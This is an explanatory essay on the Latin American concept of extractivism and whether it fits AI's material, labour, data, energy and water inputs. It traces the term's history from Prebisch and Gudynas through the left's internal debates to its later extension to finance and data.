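# Extractivism as a frame for AI's economic and environmental costs

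## What extraction means and what AI systems are made from

Latin American critics use the term "extractivism" for economies that depend on exporting raw materials. They developed the idea to describe mines, oil fields and soy plantations. Since the late 2010s, scholars and journalists have applied it to computing, and their broadest claim is that artificial intelligence is itself an extractive industry.

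Kate Crawford, an artist and research professor at the University of Southern California, is the most prominent advocate of that claim. The Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data* describes a 2021 event where she argued it, drawing on her book *Atlas of AI*. She made the claim in stronger words at Harvard in 2026, in a conversation with the architect Marina Otero Verzier published in Harvard Design Magazine as *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. There she calls AI "the extractive industry of the 21st century" and says that it rests on extraction from data, natural resources and labour. An essay from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gives less weight to the scraping of the internet and argues that AI is extractive mainly because of its ties to mining, fossil fuels and capitalism.

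Extractivism originally referred to companies removing a resource in large volume or at high intensity and exporting it raw or nearly so. A keyword entry on the term by Ortega-Uribe and Ocampo, political scientists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, lists mining, oil and gas, fracking, fisheries and plantations that grow a single crop for export. (The Uruguayan ecologist Eduardo Gudynas has a stricter definition, with a threshold.) Machinery and many of the technical staff come from abroad, local firms get little of the business, and local people are left with poisoned rivers and displaced villages. The term therefore describes a whole economic arrangement and is also an accusation. A farmer who digs a well extracts water, but nobody would call that extractivism. The entry also traces the word's spread to finance, cities, wind farms and data. This matters for AI because some of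 its inputs are taken out of the ground, while others are "extracted" only by analogy.

### What goes into a model

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights over and over until the model predicts its training material well. This requires that material, people to prepare and check it, and a great deal of arithmetic. Computers do more arithmetic each time someone asks the finished model a question.

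**Text, images and sound.** The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the official form, so the true amounts could be many times larger. The material comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from OpenAI's own web crawler. It also includes content from partners, conversations of ChatGPT users who have not opted out, text that OpenAI's earlier models wrote, and examples that the company and its vendors create, some of them with experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources,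 plus datasets under commercial licence and "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books.

Much of the raw material comes from anyone who has written or posted in public, but a novelist or forum moderator who wants to know whether their own words were used mostly cannot tell. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed the summaries of training data it could find in August 2026 and found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 more models that the group thinks should have one but don't. It grades OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

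A few suppliers, all large rightsholders with lawyers, do get paid. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) lists OpenAI's licensing deals with Axel Springer, *Le Monde*, the *Financial Times* and the Associated Press, and a $10 million deal that gave Microsoft access to the academic library of Informa, the parent company of the publisher Taylor & Francis. The paper also reports dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI over copyrighted material it used without a deal.

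**Data work** is paid human labour that prepares training material and checks model output. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, describes a cycle in which workers collect and clean data, then annotate it, for instance by outlining objects for self-driving cars or marking the sentiment of a sentence. After training, others rate the model's output for accuracy and safety. The cycle then repeats, because models drift and new situations arise. For chatbots, people also rank alternative answers, and developers use the rankings to steer the model towards the kind of reply people prefer.

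Much of this work happens in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Latin America, but most of the firms that sell it are based elsewhere. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, counts at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 20 of them with headquarters in the United States. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) finds that African outsourcing centres mainly serve North American and European companies and do little for local markets.

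The workforce is more varied than usually described, though. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) compares Argentina, where many data workers are graduates who add online tasks to a regular job to earn dollars, with Madagascar, where small local firms employ young graduates on French contracts for low pay. Where the work is done also depends on the buyer. Muldoon and colleagues point out that a Chinese developer would probably send its annotation to China's interior.

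**Chips and the minerals in them.** A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. According to estimates collected by Muldoon and colleagues, Nvidia sells 80–95% of top-end AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of AI chips, and TSMC depends on one Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns. The supply chain starts at the mines that produce the minerals in the chips.

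*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the metals in an ordinary data-centre server weighing 15.8 kilograms. The server contains more than 12 kilograms of iron and its alloys, about 1.4 kilograms of aluminium, one kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin, 10 grams of tungsten, a little over one gram of gold and less than half a gram of tantalum. AI servers need more copper, aluminium and rare earths, but their designs are proprietary, so nobody outside the manufacturers has a precise list of what they contain.

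The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. Nunbogu and Madani (2026) give the example of a plant in Lubumbashi that does the initial processing before the ore is exported, mainly to China, for refining. Australia, Chile, China and Argentina are the leading producers of lithium, which data centres need for their back-up batteries. Tubaro reports that Argentina exports its lithium largely raw because it has lacked the investment to process much of it. Of all AI's inputs, these two metals best fit the original idea of extractivism. They are also used in phones, electric cars and wind turbines, so their presence in AI hardware does not show how much of the mining is due to AI.

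**Data centres, electricity and water.** The chips sit in data centres, large buildings full of servers. According to Tubaro, the United States has the most, followed by Germany, the United Kingdom, China, Canada and France. Otero Verzier estimates that computing equipment makes up about 60% of a data centre's cost, power generation 25%, and land and building only 15%. The equipment lasts perhaps three or four years, so a site needs new chips and metals for as long as it operates. One of the biggest projects is Stratos, a complex that its developers announced for rural Utah in April 2026. At full capacity it would draw about 9 gigawatts, twice what the whole state uses today.

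Data centres run on electricity, and many of them evaporate water to carry off the heat. Power stations use water too. Estimates of how much a single prompt uses vary widely. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but one benchmark that Schön and colleagues cite found more than 33 watt-hours for a long prompt to models that reason at length before answering. ChatGPT alone was handling around 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025. At Google's figure, that many prompts would need a steady 25 megawatts, which is negligible next to Stratos. At 33 watt-hours each, they would need about 3.4 gigawatts. Neither figure is a realistic average, and neither includes training, but the gap between them is a reason to be wary of arguments, on either side, that multiply up from one prompt.

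The developer usually owns the finished AI model. OpenAI, for example, keeps the weights of its flagship models and sells access by subscription or metered use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the world's cloud capacity for training advanced models, Muldoon and colleagues report, and most large AI start-ups have a partnership with a major cloud provider. Writing the text a model is trained on, or labelling its data, does not give people a share in it. Some developers, including several Chinese ones, release their weights for anyone to download, but this mostly helps people with the hardware and skill to run them.

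### Some economic terms

Economists call a good **rival** when one person's use of it leaves less for others, and **non-rival** when any number of people can use it at once. Minerals, water, electricity and people's working time are rival. The copper in a server, for example, cannot also carry current in a house. Text and images are non-rival, so a Wikipedia article can go into ten training sets and still be available to its readers. Extraction in the literal sense, where taking something leaves less of it behind, therefore describes AI's use of physical resources and working time much better than its use of text and images. Non-rivalry doesn't settle whether copying can hurt an author, however, because readers' attention is rival, and a model that answers their questions may draw them away from the site it learned from.

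An **externality** is a cost or benefit that a transaction places on someone who had no part in it. If waste from a mine pollutes a stream, people downstream may fall ill or have to buy bottled water, and the price of the metal does not include those costs. Nunbogu and Madani describe polluted water and poorer health in many mining communities. Tubaro applies the same idea to labour. Data work in Madagascar pays so little relative to the cost of living that many of the younger workers live with their parents, who in effect cover part of the cost of French AI. This case is less clear, because the workers agreed to the wage and, without the job, their parents might have housed them anyway as unemployed graduates.

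**Value capture** is the share of a product's final value that each participant or country in its supply chain keeps. If data workers receive ten cents of a $20 chatbot subscription, they capture half of one per cent. GIZ, drawing on earlier work by Muldoon and others, describes this pattern as a structural gap between the people who create value and the firms that capture it. A small share does not prove wrongdoing, since paper is also a small part of the price of a novel, but it does show where the profits and bargaining power are. Critics of extractivism also ask who holds these in the copper and soy trades.

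Water needs two words. **Withdrawal** is all the water that a user takes from a source, and **consumption** is the part that doesn't go back. TSMC withdrew about 105 billion litres in 2022 and discharged about 71 billion litres of wastewater. If all of that wastewater returned to where it came from, the company consumed the other 34 billion, roughly a third of what it took. (The returned water can still do damage. TSMC's wastewater contained hydrofluoric acid and other toxic substances.)

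People often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption, though withdrawal can be several times larger. Schön and colleagues, for example, compare a projection of AI's worldwide withdrawals with Denmark's yearly consumption. What a figure covers matters just as much. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers only on-site cooling, while the French developer Mistral's figure of 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer also includes indirect use. The models and the answers differ too, so the more than 170-fold gap is weak evidence about which company uses water more efficiently.

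### Where the positions part

Few people dispute the list of inputs. The disagreement over whether "extractive" is the right word for them comes down largely to four questions of fact, and the answer to one does not settle the others. Does taking data deprive anyone of anything, given that the original stays where it was? Are data workers exploited, or is the work better than what else they could get, or both? How much mining does AI cause beyond what phones and cars would have caused without it, and who gains from it? How much power, water and land do data centres take from the regions that host them, compared with what they give back in taxes and jobs?

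## How the concept of extractivism arose in Latin America

Latin American economists criticised the region's dependence on raw-material exports for some sixty years before "extractivism" became the usual word for it. Forero (2023), in *Extractivismo*, a review of the concept's history, didn't find the word in classic works such as the 1948 study with which the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch opened the debate, or *Open Veins of Latin America*, Eduardo Galeano's popular history of the continent's plunder. The Ecuadorian economist Alberto Acosta remarked in 2011 that the standard Spanish dictionary had no entry for it. Forero points out that early editions of Acosta's own economic history of Ecuador didn't use it either.

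### The argument about trade

Prebisch started from the terms of trade, which are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. If a tractor costs 50 tonnes of wheat in one decade and 70 tonnes in the next, a country that sells wheat has to export 40% more of it to buy the same tractor. Prebisch and the economist Hans Singer thought that the terms of trade of raw-material exporters would worsen in this way over the long run, for two reasons. First, as people get richer they spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials, so demand for these grows slowly. Second, organised workers and large firms in industrial countries keep much of the gain from rising productivity as higher wages and profits, while in poor countries plentiful labour holds wages down and competition passes the gain to foreign buyers as lower prices. Growing more wheat more efficiently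 would therefore not solve the problem, so Prebisch recommended building industry at home.

In the 1960s and 1970s, dependency theorists described a world in which a centre in the North processes and consumes raw materials that a periphery in the South supplies. Unequal power relations, formed as capitalism spread, keep both in these positions (Langlois and Magaña Canul, *Extractivisme(s)*, 2023). The theorists agreed much less about what to do. According to Riofrancos, in *Extractivism and Extractivismo* (2020), one camp hoped for an alliance between the state and national business, while the other wanted to overthrow capitalism and dependency together. Both camps still wanted development, and later critics of extractivism broke with them over that goal.

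### The Brazilian rubber tappers

In Brazil the word already existed, with almost the opposite meaning. Rubber tappers in the Amazon lived by *extrativismo*, drawing latex from wild trees. During the 1970s and 1980s they fought large landowners for the forest, and Forero credits that struggle with the creation of "extractive reserves", protected forests where people may gather rubber, fruit or seeds as long as the forest survives. Becerra González, in *Extractivismo. Introducción y agenda* (2020), found that the academic literature uses the word both for these reserves and for the export of raw materials.

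It is less certain whether today's concept descends from the rubber tappers' word. Forero thinks it does, and that the Portuguese term gradually came to cover destructive activities too, until by the 1990s writers nearly always meant the destructive kind. But Gudynas (2015), in *Extractivismos*, treats the Brazilian meaning as a separate one and thinks the term probably spread through the phrase "extractive industries", which economists were using by the 1950s and the World Bank later made popular. (Forero cites an earlier article by Gudynas in support of the Brazilian origin, so Gudynas may have changed his mind, or he may be explaining how the term became popular, not where it came from.) Both accounts could be right if the term came from Brazil but spread through the economists' phrase.

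### The commodity boom and the new left

Between 2004 and 2014, demand from China and other growing economies drove commodity prices up steeply. The old complaint about the terms of trade became much less persuasive, because copper, oil and soy now bought more imports. Over the same period, left-wing parties won elections across the continent. By the end of 2009, about 80% of South Americans lived under progressive governments, according to Gudynas's *El nuevo extractivismo del siglo 21* (2009). These included the governments of Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Lula da Silva in Brazil, Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Evo Morales in Bolivia.

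Many of the activists who had supported these parties expected them to move away from mining and oil. Ecuador's new constitution even gave rights to nature. But the governments kept the old projects and added new ones. According to figures published in 2009 by the United Nations' economic commission for the region, primary products made up 91.9% of Bolivia's exports, including oil and gas at 46.1% and minerals at 24.8%. Brazil has far more industry, but primary products still rose from 48.5% of its exports in 2003 to 60.9% in 2009.

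Forero, drawing on Riofrancos's research in Ecuador, explains why this split the left. Until the election victories, objections to mines and wells in ecologically or culturally important places had gone together with objections that foreign companies kept the money. Higher taxes and stronger state companies largely addressed the second complaint but did nothing about the first.

Gudynas's essay, dated 7 December 2009 and subtitled "ten urgent theses", gave critics the term neo-extractivism for extraction under the left-wing governments. He argued that these governments had made some changes. They renegotiated contracts, revived state companies and took a larger share of the profits. Bolivia, for example, raised royalties and taxes on oil companies to 50% in 2006, though Argentina kept a mining law that limited royalties to 3%. But the countries still depended on selling raw materials at prices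 they did not set, and the pollution and the conflicts over land continued.

Gudynas's eighth thesis is probably the most important for what followed. It concerns social programmes, such as cash payments to poor families, that these governments financed partly from extraction. The programmes made the governments popular. They also made the mines and wells popular, since anyone who opposed a mine now seemed to oppose the payments. To keep up the payments, the governments needed ever more revenue from extraction. He also noticed that people who had once asked whether a mine was a good idea were now asking what percentage they would get.

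(The prefix "neo" has since caused confusion. Gudynas (2017), in *Los ambientalismos frente a los extractivismos*, complains that many writers use neo-extractivism for any recent extractivism, when he had meant the left-wing variety in particular.)

Acosta, who had presided over the assembly that wrote Ecuador's constitution, did much to spread the idea and broadened it. He describes extractivism as a way of accumulating wealth that began with the conquest of the Americas more than 500 years ago and has worked as a mechanism of plunder ever since. He also points out that renewable resources such as trees and fish become non-renewable when companies take them too fast for them to grow back. Langlois and Magaña Canul contrast his account with that of the historian Allan Greer, who sees extractivism as a contemporary phenomenon that resembles colonialism but is distinct from it.

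The Argentine sociologist Maristella Svampa focused on the politics of extractivism. In *Lógicas de desarrollo, extractivismo y cambio climático* (2017), she describes South America as having moved from the Washington consensus, the programme of privatisation and deregulation that many governments adopted in the 1980s and 1990s, to the "commodities consensus". Under the latter, left-wing and right-wing governments that disagreed about nearly everything else all relied on exporting raw materials for growth. Langlois and Magaña Canul explain that the word "consensus" is partly an accusation that the model's promoters treat any doubt about it as hostility to progress, which makes it very hard to question.

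### Gudynas's definition

As the argument spread, defenders of mining replied that all use of nature is extractivism, so a peasant who tills a field does the same thing as a company with an enormous soy plantation. Gudynas (2018), in *Extractivismos*, gives this reply as one reason critics needed a strict definition. He had presented one at workshops in 2008 and refined it over the following decade. He defines extractivism as a way of appropriating natural resources in large volumes or at high intensity, with half or more exported as raw material after little or no industrial processing.

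He wants to measure volume physically, in tonnes or barrels, and to count everything that a company moves and not just what it sells. By the averages he uses, a mine shifts 15 tonnes of material for each tonne of lead, 348 for copper and 7,500 for silver. Bolivia's official silver output for 2006 to 2011 was about 5,900 tonnes. Multiplied by 7,500, this comes to more than 44 million tonnes of rock and soil. (Real ratios vary from one deposit to the next, so this is only an illustration, as he says himself.)

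The definition includes intensity to cover activities that extract modest amounts but do great harm in the process, through toxic substances, explosives or damage to endangered species. Gold is the obvious case. Gudynas cites UN figures that put its toxicity to ecosystems at about ten thousand times that of copper. An activity meets this part of the definition if either its volume or its intensity is high.

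The export condition has a numerical threshold, 50% of the resource. The last condition, little or no processing, separates a country that ships copper ore from one that ships copper wire. All the conditions must hold together. Gudynas illustrates this by sorting familiar activities according to their size and where the product goes:

| Destination | Low volume or intensity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
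| Local | Food that peasants grow for themselves | Firewood from native forest | Water for irrigation or homes |
| National | Plant fibres for baskets and roofs | Ordinary fruit and vegetables | Sand and gravel for construction |
| Export | Organic food | Greenhouse flowers | **Extractivism:** minerals, oil and gas, single-crop plantations |

Only one of the nine cells is extractivism, and it includes soy plantations as well as mines and oil wells. In *Conflictos y extractivismos*, Gudynas adds shrimp farms.

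Under Gudynas's definition, environmental damage alone does not make an activity extractivism. A gravel quarry that supplies the nation's builders may wreck a valley and still fall outside the definition, because the gravel stays in the country. Gudynas wants to pick out activities whose scale depends on foreign demand, rather than rank activities by harm. A government can regulate a quarry that serves its own cities, but it has much less control over a mine whose output, investment and closure depend on world prices.

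Whether a project counts as extractivist doesn't depend on who owns it either. Foreign companies run some extractive projects and Latin American companies run others. Bolivia and Venezuela have state oil companies, and Brazil's Petrobras is partly public and partly private. Bolivian cooperatives also mine, and tens of thousands of people dig for gold illegally, alone or in small groups, in Colombia, Peru, Bolivia and Brazil. Nationalising a mine therefore does not end extractivism.

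Gudynas also objects to the phrase "extractive industries". He argues that an industry turns materials into manufactured goods, and a company that digs up copper and ships it has manufactured nothing. He also refuses to say that mines "produce" copper, since it was already there. He thinks companies and governments like the phrase because it makes people think of factories full of workers. His argument works well for copper and oil but less well for soy, because somebody has to sow soybeans and a harvest is a product in any ordinary sense. He calls plantations indirect extraction, in which people first transform the land and then take resources from it, but this is a rather strained description of farming.

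Becerra González finds that most writers share this definition or use the word in ways that fit it, but disagree about what larger claims it supports. Gudynas thinks extractivism shapes a country's economy but refuses to call it a model of development or a type of capitalism, because an economy contains much else. The German political scientist Hans-Jürgen Burchardt does call it a model of development, since states organise themselves around taxing and distributing the proceeds. The Bolivian writer Raúl Prada goes further and considers it central to capitalism, which in his view exploits nature in the periphery just as it exploits workers.

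### Spillovers and violence

People usually associate mining with local damage, such as a poisoned river or a village that has to move. Gudynas thinks a second kind of damage, which he calls *efectos derrame*, or spillover effects, is just as serious. These are changes to public policy that governments make to suit extractive projects and that then apply to the whole country. For example, if a ministry loosens its rules on environmental permits because a mining company finds them too slow, the new rules also cover tanneries, roads and housing estates hundreds of kilometres from the mine. Some governments loosen the rules before any project exists, to attract investors. The Spanish name is somewhat ironic, because *derrame* can mean an oil spill and is also a common word for the benefits that growth supposedly trickles down to the poor.

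In Ecuador, this extended to basic legal ideas. The constitution recognised rights of nature, but Gudynas recounts that the government began calling them "supposed rights" when it wanted to open Amazonian sites to oil drilling. Anyone who later relied on the same rights to oppose a dam or a plantation would presumably have met the same attitude. In Argentina, the government vetoed a law to protect Andean glaciers, mainly because of the Pascua Lama gold project. The veto left every other glacier in the country without that protection until Congress passed a new law in 2010.

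One weakness of the concept is that causes are hard to prove. Governments relax environmental rules for many reasons, and construction firms and manufacturers also lobby for looser rules. The glacier veto is a strong example because the motive was fairly clear, whereas a general decline in environmental enforcement would be much weaker evidence.

Gudynas coined another word, *extrahección*, for the worst cases, from a Latin verb he translates as tearing something out with violence. It means extraction that violates the rights of people or of nature, especially by force. His examples include protesters killed by security forces in Paraguay, and local leaders in Brazil and Colombia, several of whom were killed by hired gunmen. He says governments rarely investigate such killings and the police sometimes take part in them.

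He also makes a much stronger claim, that violations of this kind in South America are a frequent and necessary condition for very large projects, not accidents. He reasons that almost no such project would win approval if companies informed communities properly, environmental studies were rigorous and somebody counted all the hidden costs. This is hard to test, because few projects have gone through such a process. His evidence on the related question of corruption is suggestive but limited. A study of 139 cases in ten South American countries found corruption in every type of extraction and every form of ownership, including in Uruguay, which has the region's lowest corruption indicators. A collection of cases can show how widely corruption spreads, but not what proportion of projects are corrupt.

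### A language of protest

Most writers use extractivism to describe or explain an economy. Riofrancos, a political scientist at Providence College in the United States, suggests treating it first as a way of talking that activists and intellectuals developed together to fight mines and oil wells. She uses the Spanish *extractivismo* for this way of talking and the English word for what it condemns. On this view, it makes sense that the definition is a little vague, since people have used the term in marches and court cases at least as much as in economics.

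This language centres on the directly affected community, the people who live where a company wants to dig. Earlier left-wing movements spoke for a class, a nation or the whole Third World, while critics of extractivism speak for the people of a particular place, who are often Indigenous or Afro-descendant. They use the word *territorio* for land, water and way of life together. Where a company holds a concession but hasn't started work, activists describe the ruined landscape to come, which makes people feel attached to what they could lose.

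Riofrancos's main example is Ecuador. CONAIE, the national confederation of Indigenous peoples, sometimes worked with environmental groups such as Acción Ecológica. Communities and their allies held their own votes on planned mines, organised visits to the threatened land, gathered evidence about likely damage, went to national and regional courts, and physically blocked projects. In the southern highlands, some of them worked through existing organisations, such as local water associations.

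This focus on place gives protesters power. A mine has to be where the ore is, so a few hundred people on an access road can delay a project that a large march in the capital would not affect. Repeated delays influence where companies try to dig. But the same focus makes it hard to build a majority, because changing a country's economy requires winning national power and most voters don't live near a mine. Gudynas admits that the claim that mining and oil pay for the fight against poverty has strong support in the big cities, where people don't suffer the local effects. An activist's case for saving a wetland does little to persuade a city family that depends on government payments.

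### The quarrel within the left

Bolivia's vice-president, Álvaro García Linera, gave the fullest defence of that payment. He was a Marxist theorist whom Beaulieu and Postero, in *The Politics of Extractivism*, call the "premier intellectual" of the Morales government. In *Geopolitics of the Amazon* (2013; Spanish edition 2012), he answered left-wing critics of the government and of its plan to build a highway through an Indigenous territory that is also a national park.

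He begins by arguing that if extractivism means taking raw materials without transforming them much, then every society is extractivist to some degree, including the pre-capitalist farming societies that worked copper and gold. If leaving extraction behind were enough to leave capitalism, he jokes, the United States would be the first communist country in the world. He says his critics confuse a technique with an economic system, since both capitalist and non-capitalist economies can rely on extraction or do without it.

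The claim that everybody is an extractivist works against some critics of extractivism but not others. Prada tied extractivism to capitalism, and Acosta called it a mode of accumulation. Gudynas refused to equate extractivism with capitalism, and his definition excludes the peasant farmer and the village coppersmith, so the claim doesn't refute his position.

García Linera also argues that Bolivia did not choose its place in the world economy, and that no revolution has managed to escape the international division of labour by itself. If Bolivia closed its gas wells and tin mines, he says, the population would become poorer and the right would return to power and continue extracting. He would rather use the revenue to meet people's basic needs first, then to pay for education and industry so that Bolivia can leave extraction behind. He listed plants for natural gas liquids and fertiliser,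 promised large-scale lithium production and battery factories by 2014, and reported a presidential goal that by 2025 Bolivia would sell no material without some industrial processing.

He supported this with official statistics for 2005 to 2011. The share of Bolivians in poverty fell from 60% to 48%, and the share in extreme poverty fell from 38% to 24.3%. In the countryside, extreme poverty fell from 62% to 43%. Average income rose from about $1,000 a year to $2,238, and cash transfers averaged 1.1% of GDP.

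These improvements are large for six years and are the defenders' strongest evidence, but it is less clear how much the government's handling of the money contributed to them. The income figures are in dollars, so high export prices and a stronger currency would raise them even if Bolivians produced no more than before. Transfers of about 1% of GDP are too small to account for the whole fall in poverty, and higher wages and general growth probably explain much of it. South American countries with conservative governments also grew strongly during the boom. A fair test would compare Bolivia with a similar country that had the same prices but kept its old tax rules, which García Linera does not do.

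In Gudynas's account, the critics replied that, with a few exceptions, resource exports had no direct link to social assistance. (His own 2009 essay suggests Bolivia is one of the exceptions, since it describes the country's hydrocarbon tax as a direct source of money for social programmes.) State companies nearly always had a poor social and environmental record, and he sees little point in paying a family a benefit while it goes on living in a polluted place. Money could also be misused before it reached anybody. Gudynas describes an Indigenous Fund that the Morales government created and financed from gas and oil exports, where officials and local leaders diverted money, paid for projects that never existed and funded party rallies.

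Others doubted that the development plans would help the people living in their path. *Miseria de la geopolitica*, a reply to García Linera's book, lists growers of surplus coca, large-scale farmers and ranchers, and private logging companies among those who gain as the agricultural frontier advances.

García Linera's case rests mainly on the prediction that extraction would pay for its own replacement, and what happened after the boom counts against it. When prices fell in the 2010s, according to Gudynas, governments of the left and right responded by trying to export more, opening new areas to fracking and plantations, and offering companies concessions, weaker controls and even subsidies. Bolivia also missed the goal for 2025, when it was still exporting zinc as unsmelted concentrate. But this doesn't show that the critics had a better plan for 2006. Most of them were asking a poor country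 to give up its main source of foreign currency during the best prices in a generation, and García Linera was right to ask what it would live on in the meantime. His opponents had a stronger case on who was harmed by the policy, since the communities near the wells bore most of the damage while the whole country shared the benefits.

While this argument went on, people were applying the word to cities, finance and data. Riofrancos observes that by now "nearly anything, then, can be extracted". Gudynas grants that these wider uses made the problem better known, but he thinks they made the debate less precise.

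## The dispute over widening the concept beyond natural resources

Some writers deliberately extended the term beyond mines and plantations. Gago and Mezzadra (2017), in *A Critique of the Extractive Operations of Capital*, start from the outskirts of Buenos Aires, where shops that sell sportswear and domestic appliances have lenders on the premises. The borrowers have no regular wage, so the lenders accept a welfare beneficiary number instead. To repay the loans, borrowers have to find more work, much of it informal, and the lenders take a share of their earnings without employing them. According to research they cite, more than 85% of poor people on such benefits in Argentina owed money to financial firms, most of which belonged to the main banks.

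Gago and Mezzadra's aim was partly political. García Linera had defended mining and gas revenue as a way to escape the control of finance, and his critics had attacked it, but both sides treated extraction and finance as separate matters. Gago and Mezzadra argue that critics who looked only at extraction sites also made the urban poor look like passive recipients of mining money. A concept that covered indebted suburbs as well as mines might unite people in both places. That would help with the problem Riofrancos identified, that protest rooted in one place struggles to build a majority.

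Mezzadra and Neilson (2017), in *On the multiple frontiers of extraction*, work out the theory. Extraction in the literal sense is the forced removal of raw materials and life forms from the earth. In their expanded sense it also happens when capital draws on human cooperation that exists outside it. A mining company did not make the ore it sells, and a social media company did not make the friendships whose traces it analyses. A factory owner, by contrast, hires the workers, supplies the machines and sets the tasks. (The line is blurred, as Gago and Mezzadra admit, because Facebook's algorithms shape how its users deal with one another.)

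One of their examples doesn't fit this contrast. Both articles count "gold farming" as a digital form of extraction. Young migrants in China sit in warehouses for hours, playing online games to collect in-game currency for sale to players elsewhere who have more money but less time. But the migrants have a boss, a workplace and a working day, so by the articles' own comparison with the factory, gold farming is a job rather than extraction.

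Mezzadra and Neilson also reject the idea that extractivism has become the dominant form of capitalism, though later writers have been less cautious. They think people associate the word too closely with literal extraction, and that naming a whole economy after one sector is misleading anyway.

### Accumulation by dispossession

All these writers draw on an idea that the British geographer David Harvey named accumulation by dispossession in 2003, and that goes back to Marx's account of how capitalism began. English landowners fenced off common land, and the peasants who depended on it lost their livelihood. This gave the landowners more land and left employers with a supply of people who had nothing to sell but their labour. Marx called this primitive accumulation and wrote about it mainly as the transition to capitalism.

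*El extractivismo y sus despliegues conceptuales* (Domínguez Martín, 2021) recounts how later Marxists came to treat primitive accumulation as a permanent process. The economist Samir Amin argued in 1970 that rich countries were still accumulating in this way at the expense of poor ones. Massimo De Angelis extended the idea of enclosure to cities, public services and knowledge. Harvey connected the process with crises, arguing that when firms have more capital than they can invest at a profit, they use privatisation, fraud or force to acquire assets that are still wholly or partly outside the market. For example, a government might sell its water company for half of what it is worth, giving the buyer a profitable business at the public's expense.

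Gago and Mezzadra adopt the idea but think Harvey separates dispossession too sharply from exploitation, which he still pictures as waged factory work. For Marx, losing the common drove people into jobs where an employer could exploit them. The Buenos Aires loans combine dispossession and exploitation, since the debt takes part of a family's future income and forces the family to earn it.

In *Extractivism at Your Fingertips*, Chagnon, Hagolani-Albov and Hokkanen apply Harvey's idea to personal data. People must accept a website's terms of service or go without it, and the company gets a resource for little or nothing. The company's gain resembles the landowner's in Marx's story much more than the user's loss resembles the peasant's. The peasant lost the pasture and got nothing in return, while the user of a social network gets a free service and keeps the friends and opinions that the company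 recorded. People may lose something else, such as privacy or bargaining power, but that needs a separate argument.

### Total and global extractivism

By 2020 some writers were using "extractivism" to describe something close to a whole civilisation. Dunlap and Jakobsen's book *The Violent Technologies of Extraction* (2020) introduced "total extractivism", which centres on "the deployment of violent technologies aiming at integrating and reconfiguring the earth". The concept covers police and soldiers as well as softer ways of keeping people quiet, among which Chagnon and colleagues include habit-forming apps.

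Chagnon, Durante and colleagues (2022), in *From extractivism to global extractivism*, propose "global extractivism" as a tool for studying worldwide phenomena. They define extractivism as a set of practices, attitudes and power differences that sustain destructive ways of organising life. It is characterised, they say, by subjugation, violence, depletion and a failure to give anything back.

The best argument for concepts this broad is that the activities they cover depend on one another. In the chapter on data, Chagnon and colleagues argue that data collection needs servers, cables and phones, which need metals and energy, so more data collection means more mining. This causal claim is right, and it applies to AI too. But a link between two activities doesn't make them the same kind of activity, just as cooking isn't agriculture even though restaurants depend on farms.

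Widening the concept also weakens it as an explanation. The same chapter finds extractivist practices in earlier millennia of empire-building. A concept that fits Roman silver mines, Chilean copper and Facebook can't do much to explain why Chile's economy differs from Germany's, which is the kind of difference the Latin American critics set out to explain.

### Gudynas's objection

Gudynas similarly objects that widening the concept makes it "more popular but also more diffuse". According to Chagnon and colleagues, he argued in 2018 that the loss of descriptive power also undermines the search for ways a country can stop depending on raw materials.

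He had explained the connection in an interview for Pléyade's *Capitalismo del sur global* (2016), a journal issue on capitalism in Latin America. A government can deal with sewage and rubbish more or less by itself, he says, but it needs a plan to get out of an activity that depends on world prices. A country that wants to live without mining exports has to work out what its tax system and public spending would look like. He also defends smaller, careful mines that supply the home market, so he isn't proposing to do without metal.

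That plan is of little use to the borrower in Buenos Aires, who needs cheaper credit or a better wage, or to the Facebook user, who might want a privacy law. The best reason to take the objection seriously is that using one word for all three cases makes them sound like one problem with one solution.

Chagnon and colleagues reply that the logic and mindset behind extraction matter more than the particular resource. They also answer the related criticism that data extractivism does damage only online. Their most striking case is Urumqi, in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where a surveillance company's database held face-recognition records and identity scans for 2.5 million of the city's 3.5 million people. The harm there is real, but for Gudynas harm alone doesn't make an activity extractivism. The cameras in Xinjiang also serve the police more than any market, so "surveillance" and "repression"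 describe them better.

Domínguez Martín says that extractivism's Marxist ancestry made it possible to extend the concept against Gudynas's original intention. Marxists already had a general theory of how capital seizes things, and extractivism fitted into it easily. Acosta, who often worked with Gudynas, took the first step by treating extractivism as a way of accumulating wealth throughout history. Others went on to include Uber, Airbnb and data mining, and by 2020 one group was calling extractivism the main feature of global capitalism. Domínguez Martín isn't criticizing the widening, since he wants to unite the Latin American and Marxist traditions himself. The history can't show that the widening was a mistake, because an author's intention doesn't bind later users of a word.

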